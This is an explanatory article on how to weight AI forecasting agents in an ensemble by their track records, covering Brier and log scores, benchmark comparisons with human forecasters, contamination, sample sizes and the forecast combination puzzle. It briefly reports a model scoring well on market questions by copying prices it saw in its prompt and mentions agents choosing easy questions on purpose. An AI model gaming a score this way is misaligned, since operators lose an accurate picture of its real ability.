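# Weighting AI forecasters by their track record when conditions change

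## What is weighted, and what changes over time

Forecast combination is the practice of merging several probabilities for the same event into one. Here, the probabilities come from AI agents. An agent is a whole AI system that gives probabilities for questions about future events, including its language model, prompts, search tools and code. An operator who runs several agents has an ensemble, and must decide each agent's weight, which is how much its probability influences the combined forecast. The operator gives more weight to agents whose past forecasts were more accurate, but the agent with the best record may no longer be the best, and may itself have changed since it earned that record.

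Agents range from simple to elaborate. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for agents (it calls them bots), enters simple ones of its own. Each searches the news, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times and submits an aggregate of the answers. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, was more elaborate. Its maker says it ran several research processes in parallel and gave a model screenshots of the web pages that would settle the question. Weights apply to agents rather than to models, because the same model can power a good agent and a mediocre one. In that tournament, Metaculus's bot using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort beat the average of Metaculus's own bots by 11.3 points per question, while an otherwise identical bot at standard effort beat it by 4.6.

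The operator repeatedly collects a probability from every agent, combines them using the current weights, waits for the question to resolve, scores each agent, and adjusts the weights. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known, which can take a while. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI forecasters, includes some forecasts a week ahead and others ten years ahead. Some questions never resolve cleanly. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in spring 2026.

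### Scores, calibration and pools

Suppose three agents forecast whether a bill will pass this month. Agent A gives it a probability of 0.9, agent B 0.6 and agent C 0.3. One standard score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it doesn't. The other is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

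| Agent | Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log loss if yes | Log loss if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

A forecast of 0.5 always gets a Brier score of 0.25, a useful reference point. The Brier score and log loss diverge for extreme forecasts because the Brier score cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. If A had forecast 0.999 and the bill had failed, its Brier score would have been 0.998 and its log loss 6.9.

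Both are proper scores, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Under the Brier score, an agent that believes p and reports q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. An agent that believes 0.6 therefore expects a score of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and a worse score of 0.33 if it reports 0.9. Absolute error lacks this property, because the same agent can lower its expected error from 0.48 to 0.40 by reporting 1 instead of 0.6.

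An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time. A calibrated agent can still forecast poorly. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved yes, so an agent that answered 0.33 every time, without reading the questions, would have been perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would have been 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

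Two common ways to combine forecasts are the linear pool and the log-odds pool. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If three agents give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pooled probability is 0.60 with equal weights and 0.69 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-odds pool converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), takes the weighted sum and converts the result back to a probability. The three agents' log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. With equal weights of one third, the sum is 0.585, which converts to a probability of 0.64. The unequal weights give a probability of 0.74.

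The choice between linear and log-odds pooling matters most when one agent is very sure. If A moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the equal-weight linear pool rises from 0.60 to 0.63, while the log-odds pool rises from 0.64 to 0.80. The larger shift improves the forecast if A's confidence is informative, but makes it worse if A is overconfident.

### How good AI forecasters are

Metaculus's FutureEval series is the most direct comparison with people. Each season Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that only bots answer, then compares the top ten, as a team, with a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") on roughly a hundred other questions. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference in log loss, calculated as 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), where each probability is the one the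 team gave to what happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus scored the bot team at −20.03 against the Pros (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41), which means the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did to what actually happened. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, and its interval included zero (−4.87 to 2.37). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the latest season, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

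The teams were nearly equal, but the best people were still ahead individually. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result also depends on picking good bots first.

ForecastBench, the other main yardstick, is run by the Forecasting Research Institute and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. All questions are yes/no. Half of the overall score comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as conflict counts and share prices. Systems that join in different months answer different questions, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty.

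In the first round, in 2024, the experts clearly beat the best model. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected parity for November 2026. Parity likely came early, according to the institute's July 2026 statement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which names systems from the start-up Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy the institute could not distinguish from the superforecasters'.

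The p-values behind "could not distinguish" were 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, and failing to reject equality at 0.14 is weak evidence for equality. The superforecasters also last gave forecasts in 2024, and no 2026 system has answered the same questions as they did, so the comparison relies on a chain of models in between. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

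Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really database questions, and that the top systems may be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasting and has an interest in the answer, but neither objection depends on that.

FutureEval avoids the stale-baseline problem because Pros and bots answer the same questions over the same days, but its sample is small. From the two sources together, it is fair to conclude that AI forecasters are roughly on par with top humans on well-specified questions, mostly ones that resolve within months. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters on conditional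 questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

### Five kinds of change

If a hard month adds 0.05 to every agent's Brier score, all the records get worse, but the weights should stay the same because no agent has gained on another. The weights should change only when the agents' ranking or the gaps between their scores change. Five kinds of change can affect an ensemble, and they differ a good deal in whether they alter the ranking or the gaps.

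The world can change so that patterns which used to hold no longer do. The closest thing to a documented case is AI progress, which Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In early summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of hard mathematical questions, within the year. Some of the experts Alexander consulted dispute that forecasting AI poses any special problem. If all forecasters err in the same direction, reweighting can't remove the error, since no weighted average of 4%, 5% and 6% can exceed 6%. A shift changes the ranking only when agents rely on different evidence, such as one using historical base rates and another using this week's news. Such a change in ranking is plausible, but there is no clean example of it among AI agents.

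A model's knowledge also ages. The classic evidence, now dated, comes from Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024). *Are LLMs Prescient?* introduced Daily Oracle, a set of more than 31,000 questions that language models wrote from the daily news of January 2020 to December 2024, and tested models of that period on it. Over the five years, average accuracy fell by 21.55% on true/false questions and by 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models recent news articles raised accuracy, but the downward trend persisted.

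Part of that fall must reflect lost recall rather than worse forecasting, because a model with training data up to 2023 had probably read the answers to questions about 2020. For weighting, it matters whether agents lose accuracy at different rates. Two agents on the same model decline together and keep their order, while an agent on an older model should gradually fall behind one on a newer model.

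Rankings change as new models displace old ones. Only three of the ten bots in the FutureEval team of the second quarter of 2025 (pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot) were also in the spring 2026 team. Panshul42, the 2025 winner, was not in the later team. Some of this turnover is due to luck. The top ten in spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not clearly distinguish any of them from the others.

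Luck is a poor explanation, though, for the drop in rank of Metaculus's own bot using OpenAI's o3 model. It ran on nearly the same prompt in both seasons, but placed 2nd of 96 in the first and outside the top 20 of 173 in the second. Its forecasting need not have become worse, because competing bots had better models, search tools and supporting code in the second season. An operator who had fixed the forecasters' weights in mid-2025 would have kept favouring it.

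Raw scores can change because the mix of questions changes, even when every agent stays the same. In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of yes/no questions in the tournament resolved yes, compared with 33% in spring 2026. The agent that always answers 0.33 would have scored 0.18 in the earlier season and 0.22 in the later one. Its lower, better score would have come in the season when it was badly calibrated.

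The ranking of agents can also change with the type of question. On ForecastBench in October 2025, o3 led the language models on dataset questions, while GPT-4.5 led on market questions, largely by copying market prices it had seen in its prompt. An operator whose questions shifted from one type to the other would have had a different best agent, even if the agents themselves stayed the same. FutureEval added multiple-choice and numeric questions in early 2025, and in the second quarter the bot team scored −32.9 on multiple choice against −14.8 on yes/no. Metaculus suggests this as one possible reason the bots seemed to fall further behind the Pros that year.

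Lastly, a provider can change a model without changing its name. Metaculus notes slight changes over time to the GPT-4o model behind one of its bots, and could not tell whether they helped or hurt. Builders also change the models behind their bots. Panshul42's maker, for example, replaced Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 during the 2025 season. Such a change affects only one agent, or those that share its model, so it can suddenly change how the agents in the ensemble rank. The affected agent's track record then partly reflects a model version it no longer uses. It is unclear how often this matters, because nobody in these tournaments has measured the effect of a silent update separately.

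In real records, the five kinds of change occur together. The GPT-4o bot finished 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 over the next three quarters. Better rivals are the most likely cause, and Metaculus treats the decline as evidence that bots in general improved. But over the same four quarters, the provider altered the model, Metaculus switched the bot's news source and adjusted its prompt, and the tournament added two question types. An operator cannot separate these causes using the scores alone, and so needs to record the date of every known change to a model, prompt, tool or question source alongside the scores.

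## Building a track record from resolved questions

The agents in an ensemble rarely answer the same questions. One joins in March, another crashes for a week, and another skips anything about sport. Their average Brier scores then reflect the questions as much as the forecasting. A forecaster who knows the exact probability p of an event still expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.03 for an event with a 3% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss. A mediocre agent that answers mostly safe questions can therefore have a better average than an excellent one that answers mostly hard ones. *An IRT forecasting model* makes this point about human forecasters, and proposes estimating skill and difficulty together on one scale, as exam designers do. (A later section deals with agents that pick easy questions on purpose.)

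### Comparing agents that answered different questions

One correction is to compare each agent with the others on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as a forecaster's log score (log loss with the sign reversed) minus the average log score of everyone else on that question, times 100. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a question that is equally hard for everyone doesn't count against anyone. The table gives the peer scores for the bill in the previous section if it passes, first with all three agents and then without agent C.

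| Agent | Forecast | Peer score with C | Peer score without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +75.2 | +40.5 |
| B | 0.6 | +14.4 | −40.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −89.6 | n/a |

B's forecast is the same in both columns, but its score falls by 55 points when the weakest agent leaves. Average peer scores are only comparable between agents that were scored in the same group. If an operator replaces weak agents with strong ones and keeps using the old peer scores, they will overrate the agents that earned their scores against weak rivals.

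Another correction is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on it, as in ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani and colleagues describe. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as a forecaster effect plus a question effect and finds the effects that best fit all the scores.

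Suppose agents D and E answer an easy question and score 0.10 and 0.14, while E and F answer a hard one and score 0.30 and 0.28. The raw averages are 0.10 for D, 0.22 for E and 0.28 for F, which puts D ahead of F by 0.18. But D beat E by 0.04 and F beat E by 0.02, so the model puts D ahead of F by only 0.02. That estimate links D and F only through E. If the provider changed E's underlying model between the two questions, any resulting change in E's accuracy would be counted as a difference between D and F.

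For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) recomputed the leaderboard from its public code and data. An agent that submits the market price on the day forecasts are due gets an adjusted score of exactly zero, and an agent that beats the market gets a negative score. Dominus also reports a simulation in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared several scores against a known true ranking. The ranking by difficulty-adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

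On real data the market adjustment overcorrects. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.067, yet the adjustment subtracts the full 0.10. An average agent that gets such questions therefore ends up with a score 0.033 better than it should be. The bias is smaller among strong forecasters, and correcting for it changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. It matters more for an operator whose agents cover very different kinds of questions.

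Operators should also avoid setting weights from ForecastBench's headline number, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The institute first called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in an addendum to its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026). On a single question, the index equals 100 minus 100 times the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The index also drifts as the pool of questions changes. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026 because the questions had become harder, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

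When two agents have answered enough of the same questions, the operator can skip the modelling and average the differences between their Brier scores on each question. Difficulty cancels out, and so does much of the luck, because a surprising outcome worsens both agents' scores. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, compares versions of its own agent this way in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). In one test, it ran the same model inside two sets of supporting code, and the per-question scores had a correlation of 0.91. At that correlation, a paired comparison needs about one eleventh as many questions as a comparison on separate question sets. Agents that use different models will usually have less correlated scores, so pairing will save fewer questions.

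The same test gives a reason not to weight agents by how often they win. One version scored better on 51% of the questions but had a worse average score, because its bad misses were larger.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose one agent always gives the correct probability of 0.7, and another always says 0.6. When the event happens, the first agent's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, the first agent's score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The event happens 70% of the time, so the first agent leads by 0.01 on average. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.09, nine times the average lead.

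Real agents disagree by varying amounts and in both directions. If two agents' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on questions with near-even odds, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 per question. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the interval around a lead of 0.01 to just exclude zero, n must be (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 860.

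Even with 860 questions, an operator has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.01, because the measured lead will be below 0.01 half the time. An 80% chance (80% power) requires about 1,760 questions, because the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80. The table shows how the requirement changes with the standard deviation for a lead of 0.01. Halving the lead to 0.005 would quadruple the number of questions required in each case.

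| Standard deviation of paired differences | Questions for the interval to just exclude zero | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 160 | 330 |
| 0.10 | 380 | 780 |
| 0.15 | 860 | 1,760 |
| 0.20 | 1,540 | 3,140 |

The first row is included because of a result from FutureSearch, which reports a lead of 0.010 ± 0.003 over the strongest single-model agent in its comparison on 1,810 shared questions. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 in the per-question score difference. FutureSearch's score mixes yes/no and numeric questions, so this figure may not apply to another ensemble, and operators should estimate their own. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the 297 questions that Metaculus scored in spring 2026 would give 80% power to detect only leads of 0.024 or more.

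All these counts assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one election are not, because an agent that misjudges the race will probably do badly on most of them. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 860 questions carry about as much information as 230 independent ones, and matching 860 independent questions takes nearly 3,200. Metaculus typically changes a tournament question's weight when the question is highly correlated with others. An operator can account for the correlation by computing intervals from whole groups instead of single questions. Grouping by topic is not always enough, since a market crash can affect every finance question open that week.

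Luck is also more likely to mislead when there are many agents. If 20 equally good agents have paired differences with a standard deviation of 0.15, the luckiest will be about 0.011 ahead of the average after 300 questions. Dominus had the same problem on a larger scale because it tested 527 forecasters against the market price they had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 were significantly worse than that price and none was significantly better.

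Early leads can fade. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By mid-April, only one still did. The Forecasting Research Institute adds a system to the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, but waits 50 days before adding it to the main one. Dominus reports that even after 50 days, only about 70% of those in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

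### Scoring against a reference forecast

Most of the noise comes from the outcomes. If an event's true probability is θ, every agent's expected Brier score includes θ(1 − θ), which no forecast can reduce. Scoring against θ instead of the outcome would leave only the squared distance between the forecast and θ. If θ were 0.7 on every question, the agent that forecasts 0.7 would beat the agent that forecasts 0.6 by exactly 0.01 each time, and the operator would not need hundreds of questions to tell which is better.

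Nobody knows an event's true probability θ, but the other forecasts are evidence about it. *WOMAC*, short for Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), proposes scoring a forecaster against a reference forecast built from them. To score one forecaster on one question, the method uses the outcomes of the other questions to find which of the other forecasters were accurate, then averages their forecasts on the question being scored. The score is the squared difference between the forecaster's forecast and that average. In the paper's example, an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. A forecaster who said 0.06 gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88, but the penalty against a reference forecast of 0.04 is only 0.0004.

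WOMAC was tested on two forecasting contests between people. One had 1,683 entrants who each answered 50 questions, and the other, from a US government research programme, had 304 active users and 58 questions. Participants were scored on random samples of 5 to 40 questions, and those scores were used to predict their Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores in both contests.

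Forecasters might start predicting each other instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues think this unlikely, because outcomes determine who gets into the reference, which keeps out weak and noisy forecasters. That is a fair answer for weak forecasters, but it doesn't help when the accurate ones share a mistake. The theory behind WOMAC assumes that forecasts are independent given the true probability, and a crowd of 1,683 people comes closer to meeting that assumption than ten agents that run on four language models and read the same news.

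In the earlier example, two agents forecast 0.7 and 0.6, and 0.7 is correct. If the best of the other agents share a bias and the reference is 0.62, the correct agent loses by 0.006 on every question of that kind. Unlike outcome noise, this bias doesn't average out over time. The best reference in the tests averaged roughly the top 5% of forecasters, which is 84 people in the larger contest but only half an agent in an ensemble of ten. In an ensemble that small, two near-copies that both rank highly would also become each other's reference and get almost perfect scores.

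Reference scores are still appealing because they can be available early. WOMAC's reference for a question doesn't depend on that question's outcome, so an operator could in principle compute it while the question is open, although Srinivasan and colleagues tested only resolved questions. ForecastBench similarly scored forecasts on market questions against the crowd forecast, taken from market prices, until the questions resolved, and against the outcome afterwards. But an agent that copies the crowd scores very well until the question resolves. GPT-4.5 did this, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. An operator who uses reference scores should treat them as provisional, exclude agents that share a model from each other's reference, and switch to the Brier score once the outcome is known.

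### Contaminated records

A new agent has no track record, and the quick way to build one is to run it on questions that have already resolved. However, the model's training data may have included the answers, a problem known as contamination.

Douven (2026) measured the effect in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* by asking 15 language models, without search, for probabilities on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Ten were commercial cloud models, most of them at or near the frontier, and five were small models that run on a local computer. The latest training cutoff was August 2025, so no model's training data could include the outcomes of the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025.

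On the original 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the cloud models' (0.345 against 0.254). On the 94 clean questions, whose answers the cloud models couldn't have seen, the gap was 8.9% (0.340 against 0.312). The small models did about equally badly on both sets, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the cloud models did much worse on the clean questions.

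A change in the questions might also explain part of this, since 46 of the clean ones were later additions. Douven recomputed the gap on the 48 clean questions in the original set and got 13.4%. That is a small sample, but comparisons within each model point the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved after it. The ranking also changed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 2nd to 9th on the clean questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 14th to 6th. Some of this change must be noise, and Douven says 94 questions are too few to rank individual models reliably.

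On the clean questions, both small and frontier models did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5, and neither group could search for news, so the results don't show that small models forecast almost as well as frontier ones. The finding that applies to working agents is how much old questions can inflate a record.

Inflated scores on old questions distort weights more than noise does. Suppose two agents would both score 0.20 on new questions (lower is better), but one runs on a newer model that has seen the answers to half of the old questions and scores 0.04 on those. Its record on old questions averages 0.12, while the other agent's averages 0.20. Adding more old questions only makes the operator more confident in a lead that will vanish on new ones. The inflation also favours the newest model, which is the one an operator is most likely to test on old questions.

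Contamination can distort the other agents' weights too. Methods that fit weights to past data account for correlations between the agents' errors, and recalled answers change those correlations. Douven fitted weights on 160 older questions and applied them to the clean ones, where the weighted forecasts still beat a simple average. Douven writes that it is an open question whether clean training questions would have produced the same weights.

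Forecasts that agents made before the outcome don't have this problem, which is a strong reason to store every live forecast with its date. For tests on past questions, FutureSearch built a set of 1,907 resolved questions, each with a frozen collection of web pages. Its search tool returns nothing dated after the simulated day of the forecast. This keeps answers out of the search results but can't remove them from the model's memory, so the questions must also have resolved after the model's training cutoff. Published cutoffs are approximate, so a margin of a month or two is sensible.

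### Replaying a weighting rule

An operator can test a weighting rule by replaying the record in time order. For each past date, the operator calculates the weights the rule would have set using only the outcomes known by then, applies them to the agents' stored forecasts, and saves the combined probability. The benchmark is equal weighting of the same agents on the same questions. Replaying live forecasts avoids contamination because the agents don't have to run again.

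Hindsight can still affect the replay. An outcome that became known in June must not affect the weights for March, even if the question dates from January. Agents that the operator later dropped have to stay in the replay for as long as they were running, because removing them early uses knowledge of which ones would fail. Difficulty estimates need to be recomputed for each date from the scores available by then, since the usual estimate also includes later scores. An operator who tries 50 versions of a rule and keeps the best has chosen it with hindsight, so that version needs to be tested on later questions that weren't used to choose it.

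Once the rule is in use, the operator will want to compare it with equal weights often. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. If the two rules are equally good, an operator who tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points will find a "significant" difference at least once about 19% of the time, and an operator who never stops testing will eventually find one.

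Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid Sequential Inference on Probability Forecast Performance*, and Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed tests that stay valid however often the operator checks the results. The basic idea is that the operator bets imaginary money on the weighting rule, starting with 1 unit. For each question, d is the Brier score of equal weights minus that of the weighting rule, so it is positive when the rule does better. The operator multiplies the money by 1 + λd, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the outcome is known. If the rule is never better than equal weights in expectation, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check every day and declare the rule better if the money reaches 20 units.

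Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as another at every point in time. Rejecting it shows that the second forecaster was better at some point, which may be long past. Choe and Ramdas provide a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for the average advantage so far. The intervals are valid at all times at once and don't assume the advantage is constant. This suits an ensemble better because the best agent may change, and the rule's advantage may change with it.

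Being able to check the results at any time requires more data. With an advantage of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best possible stake is about 0.44, and the money takes roughly 1,350 questions to reach 20. A single one-sided test at the 5% level, planned in advance, has an even chance of detecting that advantage with about 610 questions. The operator should combine questions that are open at the same time into one bet on their average difference, and settle it before placing the next. This also prevents ten related questions from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence.

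A weighting rule's advantage over equal weights is usually harder to detect than one agent's lead over another, because both methods combine the same forecasts and so produce similar probabilities. Suppose the rule gives 0.53 and equal weights give 0.50 on questions where the true probability is 0.53. The rule's advantage averages 0.0009 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.03. It would take about 4,300 independent questions for even an ordinary 95% interval to just exclude zero, more than 14 times as many as in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament.

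## Equal weights, and when learned weights beat them

It can take thousands of questions to detect an advantage over equal weights, so an operator usually has to choose a weighting rule before there is enough data to tell which is better. Equal weights need no data. Weights learned from past scores can exploit real differences between agents, but they also reflect luck. Equal weights are therefore a better default than they seem, and learned weights beat them only under fairly specific conditions.

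### Why averaging helps

Averaging only helps if the agents disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) made this exact in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, with an identity called the ambiguity decomposition. It holds for any weights w that add up to one, where p̄ is the linear pool and y is the outcome:

(p̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²

A linear pool's Brier score equals the average Brier score of its members minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the pool's. Disagreement can't be negative, so the pool never scores worse than its members do on average, though it can score worse than the best one.

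In the earlier example, agents A, B and C gave a bill probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. If the bill passes, their Brier scores average 0.22 and their disagreement is 0.06, so the ensemble scores 0.16.

Choosing agents because they disagree can make an ensemble less accurate, since a change in one agent's forecast affects both disagreement and the average Brier score. If C had forecast 0.1, disagreement would have risen from 0.06 to 0.11, but the average Brier score would have risen more, from 0.22 to 0.33, and the ensemble's score would have worsened to 0.22. Douven warns against using an identity of this kind to argue that diversity makes crowds accurate. An ensemble needs agents whose errors are weakly correlated, which an operator can measure separately.

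### Weights for agents that share errors

Let an agent's error be its forecast minus the event's true probability, and suppose each agent's errors average zero. The variance of the ensemble's error depends on the variances and covariances of the agents' errors. The weights that minimize it are w = C⁻¹1 / (1ᵀC⁻¹1), where C is the covariance matrix and 1 is a column of ones. With two agents, the second gets a weight of (v₁ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances and c is the covariance.

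For example, two strong agents, G and H, might each have an error variance of 1, while a weaker agent, J, has a variance of 1.3. G and H run on similar models and have an error covariance of 0.95. J has a covariance of 0.5 with each. By symmetry, G and H get the same weight, so we can treat them as a single agent that forecasts their average. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95)/4 = 0.975. The two-agent formula gives J a weight of (0.975 − 0.5)/(0.975 + 1.3 − 1), or about 37%.

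| Rule | Weights for G, H and J | Variance of the ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|
| One strong agent alone | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.000 |
| Both strong agents | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.975 |
| One strong agent and the weaker one | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.825 |
| In proportion to 1/variance | 36%, 36%, 28% | 0.809 |
| Equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.800 |
| Best weights | 31%, 31%, 37% | 0.798 |

The least accurate agent gets the largest weight, because G and H mostly repeat each other. Weighting by accuracy alone moves the weights in the wrong direction and does slightly worse than equal weights. Removing H from the equal-weight ensemble raises the variance by only 0.025, while removing J raises it by 0.175.

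The best weight can even be negative. If one agent's errors have a variance of 1.3, another's have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1.05, the formula gives the weaker agent a weight of −25% and the stronger one 125%. The weaker agent is then useful mainly as a measure of the error they share. Negative weights depend heavily on the exact covariance, and they can push the combined forecast below 0 or above 1.

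Randomness in the outcomes adds the same amount to every variance and covariance, so it doesn't change the best weights, but it does make weights based on Brier scores more equal. Suppose a variance of 1 in the example stands for 0.01, so that the strong agents typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, and the randomness adds 0.14 to each Brier score. The agents' scores are then 0.150, 0.150 and 0.153, and weighting by the inverse of the Brier score gives J 32.9%, almost the same as the 33.3% it would get from equal weights.

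Shared errors also limit what more agents can add. Averaging n agents like G and H gives a variance of 0.95 + 0.05/n, which never falls below 0.95. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that for models that give true/false answers, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. They also prove a similar limit for correlated errors, where some error remains however many models are added. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden variables that drive errors in their theory have a correlation of 0.5, even the best possible combination of an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 12% of the time.

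### The forecast combination puzzle

The best weights for G, H and J depend on three variances and three covariances, and in practice an operator has to estimate all six. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) gave the formula for two forecasts and showed, on airline passenger data, that a weighted combination could beat both of the forecasts in it. Economists then spent decades trying to devise better weights and repeatedly found that the simple average did as well or better on new data, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle.

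Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, use estimation error to explain why estimated weights often fail to beat equal weights. When the best weights are close to equal, using them would improve the forecast only slightly, and the error in estimating them can easily outweigh that improvement. A simulation and a reanalysis of a published study of US output forecasts supported this. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights, because covariances add so much noise. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. The usual proof that "optimal" weights are optimal treats them as fixed numbers. When the weights are instead estimated from data, the combination can be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and it is not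 guaranteed to beat equal weights.

Using least squares to fit N weights that add up to one is a regression with N − 1 free coefficients. By a rough calculation, each coefficient adds about s/n to the expected Brier score on new questions, where s is the Brier score of the best weighted forecast and n is the number of independent questions. The table shows the total increase when s is 0.15.

| Agents | 100 questions | 300 questions | 1,000 questions |
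|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.0135 | 0.0045 | 0.0014 |
| 20 | 0.0285 | 0.0095 | 0.0029 |

These figures are too low when each agent has only a few questions. They also assume independent questions, so an operator whose questions come in related groups should use the smaller effective number from the previous section.

For G, H and J, the best weights improve on equal weights by 0.002 units of variance, or 0.00002 on the Brier scale. The operator would need about 15,000 resolved questions just for that gain to offset the error from estimating the weights.

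Equal weights do poorly when one agent is much worse than the others. Suppose J's variance is 6 instead of 1.3, which gives it a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the others. Equal weights then produce a variance of 1.32, which is worse than either strong agent alone, while the best weights produce 0.94. Fitted weights would start to beat equal weights after about 80 questions. But dropping J lowers the variance to 0.975, which achieves 90% of the possible gain, and a few dozen questions are enough to notice an agent that much worse.

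### Where performance weights have won

The strongest case for weighting people by their record comes from Roger Cooke's classical model, which engineers and risk analysts use to combine expert judgments. Each expert gives a range and a midpoint for each of several quantities, some of which the analysts already know. They score each expert on the known quantities for statistical accuracy (how often the truth falls inside the stated ranges) and informativeness (how narrow the ranges are). An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a threshold.

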